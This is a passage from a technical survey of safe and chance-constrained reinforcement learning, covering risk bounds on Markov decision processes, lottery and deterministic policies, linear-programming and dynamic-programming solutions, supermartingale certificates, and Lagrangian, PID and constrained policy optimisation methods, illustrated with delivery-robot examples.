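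It can also fail when each working state has its own bound and the agent has to use a stationary policy. One example is a lottery between two stationary policies in the five-state problem, both of which take action 2 in state 2. The first, drawn with probability 0.625, takes action 2 in state 1 and action 1 in state 3. The second takes action 1 in state 1 and action 2 in state 3. Averaged over the draw, the risks from states 1, 2 and 3 are 0.46, 0.10 and 0.50, and the reward from state 1 is 3.805. For any penalties on the three risks, at least one of the two policies scores at least as well as their average. The penalized problem therefore has a value of at least 3.805, while the best stationary policy that meets all three bounds earns 3.769.

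### Deterministic policies that are safe everywhere

In *Recursive Constraints to Prevent Instability in Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Lee, Sedwards and Czarnecki (2021) also require the policy to be deterministic, so that its behaviour is explainable. In every state, the agent should take the best safe action, or the least unsafe one if none is safe. They found that a natural algorithm for this problem may never converge.

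The example has two working states and a permitted risk of 0.85. In the first state, the agent tries to move left, towards failure, or right, towards the second state, and goes the intended way with probability 0.7. From the second state, the agent reaches the goal with probability 0.3 and otherwise returns to the first. Each step adds 1 to the total cost, so the only reason to move left is that failure ends the run sooner.

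Suppose the current policy always moves right, which has a risk of 0.59. Moving left once and then following this policy has a risk of 0.82, so the algorithm classifies "left" as safe and adopts it. But always moving left has a risk of 0.89, so the algorithm switches back to "right". It then classifies "left" as safe again, and the cycle repeats forever.

Lee and colleagues break the cycle with recursive constraints, which exclude an action from all later rounds once it has failed the safety test. In the example, the algorithm settles on always moving right. For learning methods that start with inaccurate estimates, they apply the test over horizons of one step, two steps and so on, and use an estimate that tends to overstate the risk.

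This leads to excess caution. Always moving right takes 3.33 steps on average and uses only 0.59 of the permitted 0.85. A stationary policy that moved left with probability 0.82 would use the full allowance and take 1.85 steps. In the five-state problem, a deterministic policy that satisfies the bound everywhere can never take action 1 in state 2 or state 3. The best such policy earns $1+0.9\times1.2+0.1\times1=2.18$, with no risk.

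### Carrying the remaining risk

Instead of applying the same limit everywhere, the agent can keep track of how much risk it still has. Let $\rho$ be the risk permitted from the current state $x$. The agent chooses its action probabilities and assigns a new limit $\rho_y$ to each working state $y$ that may come next. These choices must satisfy

$$\sum_a\pi(a)\Big[\kappa(x,a)+\sum_{y\in H}P(x,a,y)\,\rho_y\Big]\le\rho,$$

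and each $\rho_y$ must be at least the lowest achievable risk from $y$. If the pair $(x,\rho)$ counts as the state, Bellman's principle holds again:

$$W(x,\rho)=\max_{\pi,\,\rho_y}\ \sum_a\pi(a)\Big[r(x,a)+\sum_{y\in H}P(x,a,y)\,W(y,\rho_y)\Big].$$

Here $r$ is the reward and $W(x,\rho)$ is the best expected reward from $x$ with a permitted risk of $\rho$. In *Weak Dynamic Programming for Generalized State Constraints*, Bouchard and Nutz (2012) prove a dynamic programming principle for continuous-time problems with expectation constraints.

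In the five-state problem, an agent that starts with $\rho=0.5$ assigns a risk limit of 0.16 to state 2 and 0.8 to state 3, and again earns 3.969. Tracking the remaining risk therefore does not by itself prevent recklessness. A designer who objects to 0.8 can cap every $\rho_y$ at 0.5, which reduces the reward to 3.769. The cap also resolves the conflict between $x$ and $y$, because an agent that arrives in $y$ after a bold action has a limit of 0, while an agent that starts there has a limit of 0.5. The main drawback is the extra computation. The remaining risk is continuous, so the planner needs a grid or some other approximation, and at each step it has to choose a limit for every possible next state.

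*Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (2026) gives a related algorithm for calculating the risk incurred along a history. Shields are components that restrict an agent's actions to keep it safe. At each step, the algorithm subtracts the lowest risk achievable before the agent's choice from the lowest risk achievable after it, then weights the difference by the probability of the history so far.

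In the two-action example, the lowest achievable risk is 0.01. Choosing "fast" first raises it to $0.05+0.5\times0.01=0.055$, an increase of 0.045. The process continues after that step with probability 0.5, so a second fast step adds half as much in expectation, and so on. Always choosing "fast" adds 0.09 in total, which equals the difference between its hitting risk of 0.10 and the minimum of 0.01.

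If the permitted risk is 0.05, the agent can incur 0.04 above the minimum. It can take all of this extra risk on the first step by choosing "fast" with probability $8/9$ and then always choosing "slow". The mean duration is 6.44, the same as with the stationary policy. Because of the weighting, however, a dangerous action in an unlikely history adds very little risk, which is why a policy can allow reckless actions in a rare state.

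### A budget that no run may exceed

McMahan and Zhu (2024), in *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, replace the average with a limit on each run. An anytime constraint requires that the accumulated cost stay within a budget $B$ at every time, with probability one:

$$\mathbb{P}^\pi\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{k}c_t\le B\ \text{ for every } k\le N\Big]=1.$$

Their example is a car with a limited tank. Fuel use is a cost and refuelling is a negative cost. The constraint has to hold throughout the journey, because the car cannot run on fuel from a later refuelling stop.

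The agent needs to remember the cost it has accumulated. Suppose the total cost must never exceed 1, and the first step costs 0 or 1 with equal probability. At the second step, the agent can choose a reward of 10 at a cost of 1, or no reward at no cost. An agent that remembers the first cost gets an average reward of 5, whereas one that doesn't must always choose the second option and gets 0. McMahan and Zhu therefore add the accumulated cost to the state and allow only actions that are sure to fit the budget, as described earlier for budgets that hold with probability one. They build this larger MDP forwards from the start, and one of its deterministic policies is optimal.

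Anytime constraints avoid Haviv's problem because the agent's allowed actions depend on its remaining budget, not on costs in runs that did not happen. Haviv notes that constraints on each sample path preserve Bellman's principle. Piunovskiy's *Dynamic programming in constrained Markov decision processes* (2006) shows that a problem with an almost-sure bound on a discounted loss can be rewritten as a standard MDP. In Haviv's example, though, a limit of 0.125 on every path would rule out all policies, since half of all runs enter chain 1 whatever the agent does.

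The problem is harder to solve than with an expected-cost bound. McMahan and Zhu prove that it is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case efficiently. An instance with one state and two actions can already encode the knapsack problem of picking the most valuable set of items within a weight limit. With two or more budgets, even finding a policy that satisfies them all is NP-hard. The problem can be solved efficiently if the costs need only a few digits of precision. Otherwise, McMahan and Zhu round the accumulated costs. The resulting policy earns at least the optimal reward but may exceed the budget by a small chosen amount. This method is efficient as long as no single cost is too large.

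For an agent that cannot avoid all danger, the greater drawback is that an anytime constraint cannot permit a 5% chance of failure. If entering the forbidden set counts as 1 against the budget, a budget below 1 forbids any risk of failure, and a budget of 1 permits any level of risk. We could instead count the one-step risk $\kappa$ at each step. The average of its sum over runs is the hitting risk, so limiting the sum in every run also limits the hitting risk. But with a budget of 0.05, the delivery robot could take one fast step or 50 slow ones and would then have no permitted action left.

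The table compares the requirements in the five-state problem.

| Requirement, with a limit of 0.5 | Reward from state 1 | Risk from state 1 | Risk from state 2 | Risk from state 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hitting risk from state 1 | 3.969 | 0.50 | 0.16 | 0.80 |
| Hitting risk from every working state | 3.769 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Hitting risk from every working state, deterministic policy | 2.18 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
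| Sum of one-step risks in every run | 2.18 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

### When the starting state changes

A constraint imposed at the start also makes the policy depend on the starting state. In the five-state problem, the policy computed for state 1 has a risk of 0.8 if a run begins in state 3, so it is not allowed there. If a run begins in state 2, the policy is allowed but too cautious. It earns 1.8 with a risk of 0.16, while the best allowed policy for state 2 takes action 1 with probability 0.53 and earns 1.906.

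Tercan and Ozay derive three bounds on how much the optimal value can change with the starting distribution. The tightest in their numerical comparison uses the price of risk from the original solution. In the five-state problem this price is $2.2/0.64=3.4375$. At that price, the best achievable reward minus the cost of the risk is 1.25 from either state 2 or state 3. The reward from any mixture of these two starts is therefore at most

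$$1.25+3.4375\times0.5\approx2.969.$$

The bound is close to the true optimum of 2.875 from state 3 but far too high from state 2. It is still useful because the designer needs to solve the constrained problem only once and can then use the bound to estimate whether a new starting state justifies solving it again.

When the starting state is random, allowing more risk from some starts and less from others can raise the average reward. Suppose 53.1% of runs begin in state 3 and the rest in state 2. The original policy has an average risk of 0.5 and earns 2.969, which is optimal for this mixture. If each start has to meet the limit separately, the average reward falls to 2.421. Tercan and Ozay point out that a policy can be optimal for every start if it depends on where the run began, but this requires solving a separate problem for each initial state.

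### Five per cent overall, ten per cent in some runs

The lottery policy in the two-action example redistributes risk in the same way, using a random draw instead of a random start. Its overall risk is 5%, but the delivery robot's risk is 10% in the $4/9$ of runs where it always moves fast and 1% in the rest.

One argument for accepting this is that every run has a 5% risk before the draw. If the robot draws separately for each run, the number of falls in 100 runs has the same distribution as under the stationary policy with a 5% risk. An owner who cares only about how many parcels arrive has no reason to prefer one policy to the other.

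The stationary policy also exceeds the 5% limit whenever it randomly chooses "fast", because the risk from that moment is $0.05+0.5\times0.05=0.075$. Ruling out every draw that raises the risk above the limit requires deterministic policies, which in this example means always moving slowly.

One argument against the lottery is that its 10% risk lasts for the whole run, whereas the 7.5% risk lasts for one step. After a draw that gives 10%, the operator knows that the run has twice the permitted risk and could still change the policy. If the robot carried a passenger, it would be hard to justify the journey to that person on the grounds that other passengers are travelling more safely.

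The timing of the draw also affects how much the number of falls varies from day to day. If one draw sets the policy for a whole day of 100 runs, the expected number of falls still averages five over all days, but it is ten on some days and one on others. The standard deviation of the daily number rises from 2.2 to 5.0. The 5% bound holds in both cases, so it gives no protection against bad days.

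In the two-action example, the stationary policy has the same mean duration as the lottery and keeps the risk at 5% whenever the robot is about to choose. At the jammed door, drawing at the start gives some runs a risk of 20%, although the limit is 16%. The policy that may give up at each step succeeds just as often, and its risk stays at 16% for as long as the robot keeps trying. A lottery is easiest to defend when failures are interchangeable and each run has its own draw. When a particular person bears the risk of a run, the limit should also hold after the draw.

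## Computing a policy when the model is known

With finitely many states and known transition probabilities, a computer can find the best policy under most of the requirements described so far. The amount of computation depends on what information the policy needs. For some requirements, the current state is enough, while for others the policy also needs the time or a record of past violations.

### Counting unknowns and equations

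For a process that stops, the linear program for the best p-safe policy has one unknown for each pair of working state and action, and one balance equation for each working state. *Convex duality for stochastic shortest path problems in known and unknown environments* (2022) derives the same structure for shortest-path problems, in which the agent minimises its total cost until it reaches a target. The derivation starts the process in each of $N$ states with equal probability and multiplies the occupation measure by $N$, so a risk bound added to that program would have to be $Np$ instead of $p$.

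The table gives the counts for 1,000 working states, 10 actions and, where there is a fixed horizon, 100 steps. Each program also has one inequality for the bound on risk or cost.

| Formulation | Unknowns | Balance equations |
|---|---|---|
| Process that stops, or discounted costs | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| Process that may never stop (average-reward program) | about 20,000 | about 2,000 |
| Fixed horizon | 1,000,000 | 100,000 |
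| Fixed horizon with a flag for past violations | 2,000,000 | 200,000 |

Discounting adds no unknowns, because it only multiplies the transition probabilities in the balance equations by the discount factor. A fixed horizon of 100 steps makes the program 100 times as large, because the best action may depend on the number of steps left.

The flag adds less computation than the table suggests. After a violation, only the running cost matters, so an ordinary dynamic program can compute the best continuation once for all risk limits. Schmid and colleagues (2023) therefore repeat only the computation for safe states with no past violation. *Solving Mission-Wide Chance-Constrained Optimal Control Using Dynamic Programming* had earlier restored the Markov property by adding a function to the state, which is much harder to compute with than a flag.

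The number of nonzero coefficients also depends on how many states each action can lead to. If each action can lead to five states, each unknown appears in at most six balance equations, and the program for a process that stops has at most 70,000 nonzero coefficients, including those in the risk bound. If every action can lead to every state, that program has about 10 million, and the fixed-horizon program has about a billion.

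### One large program or many small ones

Instead of solving the large program, a planner can put a price on failure and solve an ordinary dynamic program for each price. The bisection method in the 2023 paper starts with a price of zero and an upper limit equal to

$$\frac{\text{cost of the safest policy}-\text{lowest possible cost}}{\text{highest possible safety}-\text{required safety}}.$$

For the two-action example with a permitted risk of 0.05, the initial interval of prices has length $(10-2)/(0.99-0.95)=200$ steps. Each round halves the interval, and the final policy is a lottery between the policies found at the two ends of the last interval. The lottery's excess cost is at most a quarter of that interval's length, so after 16 rounds it is below a thousandth of a step.

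*Joint Chance Constrained Optimal Control via Linear Programming* (Schmid, Fochesato and colleagues, 2024) replaces the bisection with two linear programs and obtains an exact optimum for finite problems. The unknowns are the penalty for failure and, for each combination of state, flag and step, the lowest expected cost from there on, including that penalty. Each combination has one inequality per action. For the example size, this gives about 200,000 unknowns and two million inequalities, the reverse of the counts in the table, because this formulation is the dual of the program in occupation measures.

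The first program finds the Lagrange multiplier by maximising the value at the starting state. It may leave the values of other states too low, so an agent that used them to choose actions could choose badly. The second program therefore fixes the multiplier and maximises a weighted sum of all the values. Two backward recursions then find the lowest-cost and the safest of the policies that are optimal for this multiplier, and choosing between them at random, with suitable probabilities, meets the safety requirement. The printed formula for the permitted actions in these recursions mistakenly omits the immediate cost.

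### Why deterministic policies are hard to find

The linear program is easy to solve because the agent can randomise. Suppose the delivery robot is equally likely to start in any of three corridors. Each corridor has a risky shortcut, and the robot faces no risk if it avoids the shortcuts.

| Corridor | Steps saved by the shortcut | Risk of the shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 0.07 |
| 2 | 6 | 0.06 |
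| 3 | 6 | 0.06 |

The overall risk must be at most 0.04, so the risks in the three corridors may add up to at most 0.12. A robot that can randomise selects shortcuts by the ratio of steps saved to risk, highest first. It always takes the shortcut in corridor 1 and takes the one in corridor 2 with probability $5/6$, which saves $13/3\approx4.33$ steps on average.

A deterministic robot has to use each shortcut always or never. If it uses the one in corridor 1, it can't use another without breaking the constraint, and it saves only 2.67 steps on average. Using the shortcuts in corridors 2 and 3 is best and saves 4. Finding the best combination is the knapsack problem. With 1,000 states and 10 actions in each, there are $10^{1000}$ deterministic stationary policies. *Deterministic Policies for Constrained Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (McMahan, 2024) credits a 2000 paper by Feinberg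 with the proof that finding the best deterministic policy under a bound on expected cost is NP-hard.

Finding *some* deterministic p-safe policy is easy, because the linear program has a solution that randomises in at most one state. Replacing the random choice in that state with the safer of the two actions keeps the risk within the bound. In the corridors, this gives the policy that saves 2.67 steps, two thirds of what the best deterministic policy saves.

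### A polynomial-time approximation

McMahan's algorithm finds a deterministic policy that keeps within the budget and earns almost the best possible reward. It reverses the problem, minimising the cost subject to a minimum reward. The state includes a demand $v$, the expected reward that the agent must still earn. At each step the agent chooses an action $a$ and a new demand $v_y$ for every possible next state $y$, such that

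$$r(x,a)+\sum_y P(x,a,y)\,v_y\ge v.$$

This resembles the earlier method of assigning a remaining risk to each next state, but rounding is safer here. Rounding the demands down may make the agent earn slightly less than it should, but its cost stays within the budget.

Choosing demands for all the next states at once is itself a knapsack problem. The algorithm therefore goes through them one at a time, keeps a running total of the expected reward, and rounds that total as well. For a permitted loss of $\varepsilon$, with $n$ states, $m$ actions, $N$ steps and rewards of size at most $r_{\max}$, the running time is of order

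$$\frac{N^7 n^5 m\,r_{\max}^3}{\varepsilon^3}.$$

This is polynomial, but far too slow for the example size. Even if $\varepsilon$ is as large as the biggest one-step reward, the formula gives $10^{30}$ operations, which would take about 30,000 years on a computer that does $10^{18}$ operations per second. McMahan describes a faster variant that rounds differences instead of sums, but the result's importance is mainly theoretical. An earlier approximation scheme for expected costs needed strong assumptions, such as a constant horizon.

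The running time is polynomial only if the rewards are not too large. A second version guarantees a given percentage of the optimum, and its running time grows only logarithmically with the reward range, but it requires non-negative rewards. Both versions allow one constraint, which may bound either the expected cost or the cost of every run.

McMahan excludes chance constraints because even finding a policy that satisfies one is NP-hard. That result can't apply to every chance constraint in the sense used here. If the constraint bounds the probability of entering a forbidden set, computing the safest policy shows whether any policy satisfies it. Adding a flag to the state to record entry also turns the constraint into a bound on expected cost, which McMahan's algorithm accepts. The problem is harder when the constraint bounds the probability that an accumulated cost exceeds a budget, because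 the state must then include the running total, and the number of possible totals can grow exponentially with the number of digits in the costs.

### Searching part of the state space

When the robot starts from a known place, a good policy may visit only a small fraction of the states. Heuristic search avoids building the rest of the model. For constrained shortest-path problems, one approach works with occupation measures:

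1. Build the model for the starting state and its immediate successors.
2. Treat states not yet explored as temporary endpoints, and assign each a lower bound on its remaining cost and remaining risk.
3. Solve the linear program for this partial model.
4. Explore the endpoints that the solution reaches with positive probability, and solve again.

The search stops when the solution reaches no temporary endpoint. The policy is then optimal, because the lower bounds made unexplored routes look at least as good as they are, and the program still selected this policy. Zero is always a valid lower bound for non-negative costs, but tighter bounds let the search ignore more states.

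*Solving Constrained Stochastic Shortest Path Problems with Scalarisation* (2025) instead combines the main cost and the constrained costs into one weighted sum, which leaves an ordinary shortest-path problem for each choice of weights. Search algorithms for unconstrained problems, such as LAO*, can then solve each of these problems. At the best weights, several policies may tie, as "always fast" and "always slow" do at a penalty of 88.9 steps, and the agent may have to mix them.

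If the agent can't observe the state exactly, it has to plan with a belief, a probability distribution over states. RAO*, which Santana, Thiébaux and Williams introduced in 2016, searches a tree of beliefs under a chance constraint. Let $r(b)$ be the probability, under belief $b$, that the process is in the forbidden set now. The probability of a violation now or later is

$$R(b)=r(b)+\big(1-r(b)\big)\sum_o \mathbb{P}(o\mid b,\text{safe})\,R(b_o),$$

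where $b_o$ is the belief after a safe step and observation $o$. If the present risk is 0.02 and two equally likely observations lead to remaining risks of 0.01 and 0.05, the total is $0.02+0.98\times0.03\approx0.049$.

RAO* uses lower bounds on cost and risk, and discards an action if the lower bound on its risk exceeds the limit. The tree still grows quickly. With 10 actions and two possible observations, there are 3.2 million sequences of five action-observation pairs.

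### Continuous states on a grid

A robot's position and speed are real numbers, so dynamic programming needs an approximation. The usual approximation divides the state space into cells, represents each cell by one point, and estimates the transition probabilities between cells. Dynamic programming then works backwards from the last step, as in a finite problem.

Suppose that the exact probability of success, as a function of the state, changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance, that no cell crosses the edge of the forbidden set, and that every state is within distance $h$ of its grid point. Moving a state to its grid point then changes the probability by at most $Lh$. Each backward step adds at most one such error, and averaging over next states doesn't amplify the earlier ones, so after $N$ steps the error is at most

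$$N L h.$$

Halving $h$ halves this bound, but it doubles the number of points along every dimension. A grid with 11 points per dimension has 121 points in two dimensions and about 1.8 million in six.

Schmid and colleagues show how large the error can be in practice. Their 2024 test has a simulated robot on a 10-by-10 field, with 121 grid points, 12 actions and 15 steps. If the success probability changed by just 0.1 per unit of distance, the bound would already exceed 1, which is useless for a probability. The actual errors were much smaller, but big enough to break the requirements:

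| Task | Required probability of success | On the grid | With continuous motion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in the safe set | 0.90 | 0.900 | 0.864 |
| Reach the target | 0.60 | 0.600 | 0.558 |
| Reach the target safely | 0.25 | 0.250 | 0.234 |

In the first task, the robot failed in 13.6% of runs, above the permitted 10%. Some of the error may come from the transition probabilities, which Schmid and colleagues estimated from 400 random trials for each state and action. A designer could require a higher probability of safety on the grid and check the result by simulation. The constrained policy still had a cost of only 3.6 on the grid, compared with 11.9 for the safest policy.

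### Linear programs over a class of functions

Kariotoglou and colleagues avoid the grid by approximating the highest probability of reaching the target safely. Let $V_k(x)$ be this probability from state $x$ at step $k$. It satisfies

$$V_k(x)\ge\int V_{k+1}(y)\,P(dy\mid x,a)\quad\text{for every working state }x\text{ and action }a,$$

and is the smallest function that does so. Minimising the average of $V_k$ subject to these inequalities is a linear program, but one with infinitely many unknowns and inequalities.

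To make it finite, Kariotoglou and colleagues write $V_k$ as a weighted sum of $M$ fixed bell-shaped functions, so that only the $M$ weights are unknown. They then impose the inequality at a random sample of states and actions. If the sample size is at least

$$\frac{2}{\varepsilon}\Big(M+\ln\frac1\beta\Big),$$

then with probability at least $1-\beta$ the solution violates the inequality for at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of states and actions. The method works backwards and solves one such program for each time step. When the noise is a mixture of normal distributions and the safe and target sets consist of boxes, the integrals have exact formulas.

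They tested the method on simple linear systems with a horizon of five steps, using $\varepsilon=0.05$ and $\beta=0.01$.

| State and input dimensions together | Functions | Sampled inequalities | Time for each program | Mean difference between predicted and simulated success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 100 | 4,184 | 6 s | 0.07 |
| 6 | 500 | 20,184 | 135 s | 0.10 |
| 8 | 1,000 | 40,184 | 970 s | 0.22 |

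In eight dimensions, a grid with 10 points per dimension would have 100 million state-input pairs. The sampled program is much smaller, but its prediction was off by 22 percentage points on average.

The computed function also cannot guarantee safety. Even if the inequality held everywhere, the function would be an upper bound on the probability of success, so the true risk could be higher than predicted. Sampling weakens even that bound. The method is therefore better for finding a policy than for proving it safe, and evidence of safety has to come from simulation. In one test, a model race car with six state dimensions and two inputs had to take a tight corner around an obstacle. The policy succeeded in at least 99 of 100 simulated runs from each of two starting states.

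### Supermartingale certificates

Proving that a given policy is safe requires an upper bound on its hitting risk. The barrier certificates described earlier provide one, and they also work for continuous states. In this setting a certificate is a non-negative function $B$ that is at least 1 on the forbidden set and satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}^\pi[B(X_{t+1})\mid X_t=x]\le B(x)\quad\text{for every working state }x.$$

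A process whose expected next value is never higher than its current value is a supermartingale. If we stop the process at the target or the forbidden set, the expected value of $B$ at any later time is therefore at most its starting value $B(x)$. But that expected value is at least the probability of having already failed, because $B\ge1$ after a failure and $B\ge0$ otherwise. Letting the time go to infinity gives

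$$\mathbb{P}_x^\pi[\tau_U<\tau_E]\le B(x).$$

For example, suppose a robot moves away from a drop by 0.1 m per step on average, with normally distributed noise of standard deviation 0.2 m. If $d$ is its distance from the edge in metres, $B=e^{-5d}$ is a certificate, since

$$\mathbb{E}\big[e^{-5(d+0.1+0.2Z)}\big]=e^{-5d}\,e^{-0.5+0.5}=e^{-5d},$$

where $Z$ is a standard normal variable. A robot that starts 1 m from the edge therefore has a risk of at most $e^{-5}\approx0.0067$ of ever falling. The true risk is about 0.0038. The certificate overstates it because a robot that falls usually goes some way past the edge, where $B$ is greater than 1.

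The inequality must hold at every working state, so checking it at sampled points does not prove it. For polynomial dynamics, a computer can search for a polynomial $B$ and prove the inequality algebraically, but the search grows rapidly with the dimension and the degree. If the search fails, a certificate of another form may still exist.

An overestimate also limits what the robot may do. In the two-action example, if a certificate overstated every risk by a factor of 1.8, a policy whose certified risk met a limit of 0.05 could have a true risk of at most 0.028. The mean duration would rise from 6.4 steps to 8.4.

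### Convex planning, scenarios and replanning

Chance-constrained planners often choose a sequence of inputs, sometimes with a fixed feedback rule that corrects deviations, and require the planned path to be safe with high probability. This avoids computing a value for every state. The 2023 paper by Schmid and colleagues describes convex methods of this kind as computationally superior to dynamic programming, but limited to convex safe sets and particular kinds of dynamics and noise.

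Convex risk allocation usually assumes linear dynamics and normally distributed noise. For each wall and time step, the planned position must leave a margin that depends on that step's share $\delta_t$ of the risk:

$$a^\top\bar x_t\le b-\sigma_t\,\Phi^{-1}(1-\delta_t),\qquad\sum_t\delta_t\le\delta.$$

Here $\bar x_t$ is the planned state, the wall is the plane $a^\top x=b$ with $a$ of length 1, $\sigma_t$ is the standard deviation of the position along $a$, and $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. If the inputs don't affect $\sigma_t$ and each risk share is at most 0.5, these constraints are convex, and an optimiser can choose the path and the risk shares together. With two inputs per step, 12 walls and 100 steps, it chooses 200 input values and 1,200 risk shares. Adding state dimensions doesn't change these numbers.

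An obstacle in the middle of the space makes the planning problem non-convex, because the planner must decide which way to go around it. Each decision adds binary variables, and Kariotoglou and colleagues note that the computation can then grow exponentially with the horizon.

Scenario sampling draws many independent noise sequences and requires the plan to be safe in all of them, so it doesn't need to assume normal noise. If the problem is convex in the inputs for each sequence, the sample-size formula given earlier applies, with $M$ now the number of inputs to choose. A plan with 200 inputs, a permitted risk of 0.05 and 99% confidence needs 8,185 sequences. With that many, the average risk of the resulting plans is at most about 0.024, so roughly half the permitted risk goes unused. The formula gives no guarantee for a path around an obstacle, because that problem isn't convex.

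Stochastic model predictive control can use either of these methods to replan at every step. It can then respond to disturbances that a fixed plan cannot, but it has to solve each planning problem before the next input is due. The risks of successive plans add up, so long tasks need either a smaller risk limit for each plan or a record of the risk already taken. If the noise is unbounded, a disturbance may also leave the system in a state where no plan meets the next limit.

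Choosing a single input sequence can reduce performance even when the risk calculation is exact. Schmid and colleagues point out that the achievable combinations of cost and risk may then not form a convex set, so minimizing cost plus a penalty for failure may not yield the best plan, whatever the penalty. Choosing randomly between two input sequences could recover the lost performance.

### Measured run times

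The published times come from different computers and different problems, so they give only a rough idea of what is practical.

| Source | Method | Problem size | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Joint Chance Constrained Safe-Optimal Control* (2026) | Dynamic programming with cost levels in the state | 562,500 combinations of position and cost level, 15 steps | 80–110 s for each price |
| Schmid and colleagues (2024) | Linear programs with a flag | 121 states, 12 actions, 15 steps | 391 s, or 579 s for reaching a target safely |
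| Kariotoglou and colleagues (2014) | Linear programs over a class of functions | 8 state and input dimensions, 5 steps | 970 s for each step |

The 2024 programs were slow to solve for their size, with about 3,900 unknowns and 44,000 inequalities for the task of staying safe. One reason may be that the noise could carry the robot to many different cells, so each inequality involved many unknowns. Computing a policy for reaching a target safely takes longer because the flag has three values (still trying, succeeded and failed). Dynamic programming solved a much larger problem in less time for each Lagrange multiplier, but it must be repeated for several multipliers.

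### What a conservative bound costs

A method that overestimates risk never accepts a policy that exceeds the risk limit, but it may reject much better policies that meet it. Schmid and colleagues (2023) measured this loss by comparing their exact method with Ono and colleagues' union-bound method. A simulated vehicle had to stay near the centre of a field, but the lowest-cost positions were unsafe. With a required safety probability of 0.6, the exact method's policy had a cost of 4,122, compared with 5,822 for the union-bound method.

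One experiment separated two sources of loss at a required safety of 0.1, which is too low for most uses but makes the effect easy to see. The union bound gave a cost of 4,113. Measuring safety exactly, while still generating policies with the union bound, reduced the cost to 3,330. Generating the policies with the flag as well reduced it to 1,522. The loss is usually smaller when the safety requirement is strict. In another layout, where both policies had a true safety of 0.9, the cost was 7,260 with the flag and 7,580 without it.

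The union bound can even be lower for the more dangerous policy. Suppose the horizon has three steps and a process that becomes unsafe stays unsafe. One policy fails with probability 0.1 at the first step, and another fails with probability 0.2 at the last. The bound counts the early failure three times, so it is 0.3 for the safer policy and 0.2 for the other. If both have the same running cost, no penalty on failure will make the planner choose the safer one.

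In a simulated fishery, the aim was to catch as much as possible over 100 steps while keeping the stock above a critical level with probability at least 0.75. No policy was acceptable under the union bound, because a collapsed stock rarely recovers and the bound counts the same collapse many times. The exact method found a policy that met the requirement and caught 130 units. When a conservative method finds no solution, computing the exact risk of the safest policy shows whether the requirement is impossible or the bound is too loose.

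## Learning under a bound on expected cost

The methods so far assume the transition probabilities are known. A robot in an unfamiliar building has to learn them, or at least their effects, from its own runs, and some of those runs may end in a fall. Whether the final policy meets the cost bound is therefore a separate question from whether the policies the agent uses during training meet it.

### Lagrangian methods

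The simplest approach again puts a price on cost, but with estimates in place of exact values. The agent runs its current policy $\pi_k$ and uses the runs to estimate the expected reward $J(\pi_k)$ and the expected cost $J_C(\pi_k)$. If $\theta$ stands for the policy's parameters, such as the weights of a neural network, each round consists of a policy step and a multiplier step:

$$
\begin{aligned}
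\theta_{k+1}&=\theta_k+\eta_1\big(\nabla J(\pi_k)-\lambda_k\nabla J_C(\pi_k)\big),\\
\lambda_{k+1}&=\max\{0,\ \lambda_k+\eta_2\,(J_C(\pi_k)-d)\}.
\end{aligned}
$$

The policy step improves the reward minus the multiplier $\lambda$ times the cost, and the multiplier step adjusts $\lambda$ by the same rule as in Cordiano and colleagues' method. Neither step needs a model of the transitions.

The Lagrange multiplier, which sets the weight of the penalty on cost, reacts late to changes in the cost. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, point out that the multiplier is a running total of past excesses over the bound, which control engineers call integral control. It keeps rising while the cost is above the bound, so it peaks when the cost comes back down to the bound and pushes the cost well below it. The multiplier then falls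 until the cost rises above the bound again.

The two-action example shows this in its purest form. Suppose we adjust the expected number $x$ of fast steps directly, with a permitted risk of 0.05. The mean duration is $10-4x$ and the hitting risk is $0.01+0.045x$. With very small steps, the two updates become

$$\dot x=4-0.045\,\lambda,\qquad \dot\lambda=\eta_2\,(0.045\,x-0.04),$$

and differentiating the first equation gives

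$$\ddot x=-0.045^2\,\eta_2\,\big(x-\tfrac89\big).$$

This is the equation of a weight on a spring without friction. The solution circles the optimum, where $x=8/9$ and the Lagrange multiplier is 88.9, and never settles there. Stooke and colleagues cite a 1988 analysis by Platt and Barr in which the curvature of the objective and the constraint provides the friction. Here the objective and the constraint are both linear, so they provide no friction.

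To remedy this, they add two terms to the Lagrange multiplier, one proportional to the current excess and one that depends on how fast the cost is changing. Engineers call the resulting rule PID control. In the example, a proportional term with coefficient $\beta$ adds the friction term $-0.045^2\beta\,\dot x$ to the right-hand side, and the oscillation dies out. The other term makes the multiplier respond earlier to changes in cost, but Stooke and colleagues warn that it may cause instability.

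Researchers have proved that, under certain assumptions, Lagrangian methods converge to an optimal policy that meets the bound. This guarantee covers only the final policy. The proofs require the Lagrange multiplier, which sets the weight on cost, to change more slowly than the policy, and Stooke and colleagues note that many policies may therefore violate the bound before the multiplier takes full effect. The evidence that PID control improves behavior during training is experimental. On a simulated task with a cost limit of 200, the cost oscillated throughout training under the standard method, while PID control damped the oscillations and kept the cost within the limit.

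A high initial Lagrange multiplier does not reliably solve the problem either. In *Constrained Policy Optimization*, Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017) tried an initial multiplier of 1,000 on two simple tasks. It kept the cost within the bound but could greatly reduce the reward. They also argue that the protection may not last, because the multiplier falls while the agent behaves safely. In one task, a simulated four-legged robot stayed roughly within its bound until it learned to run, around iteration 350. Its cost then rose faster than the multiplier could increase to correct it.

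### Constrained policy optimisation

Achiam and colleagues wanted every policy during training to stay close to the bound. Their method, constrained policy optimisation (CPO), predicts the cost of a new policy before the agent uses it. The prediction relies on the cost advantage $A_C(x,a)$, which is the extra expected cost of taking action $a$ once in state $x$ and then returning to the old policy. Each update solves

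$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{maximise}\quad & \text{the predicted reward of }\pi\\
\text{subject to}\quad & J_C(\pi_k)+\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\pi_k,\,a\sim\pi}\big[A_C(x,a)\big]\le d,\\
& \text{average divergence of }\pi\text{ from }\pi_k\le\Delta.
\end{aligned}
$$

The prediction uses actions from the new policy but states from the old one, because the agent has data only on the states it has visited. The last constraint defines a trust region, a neighbourhood of the old policy where the prediction should be accurate.

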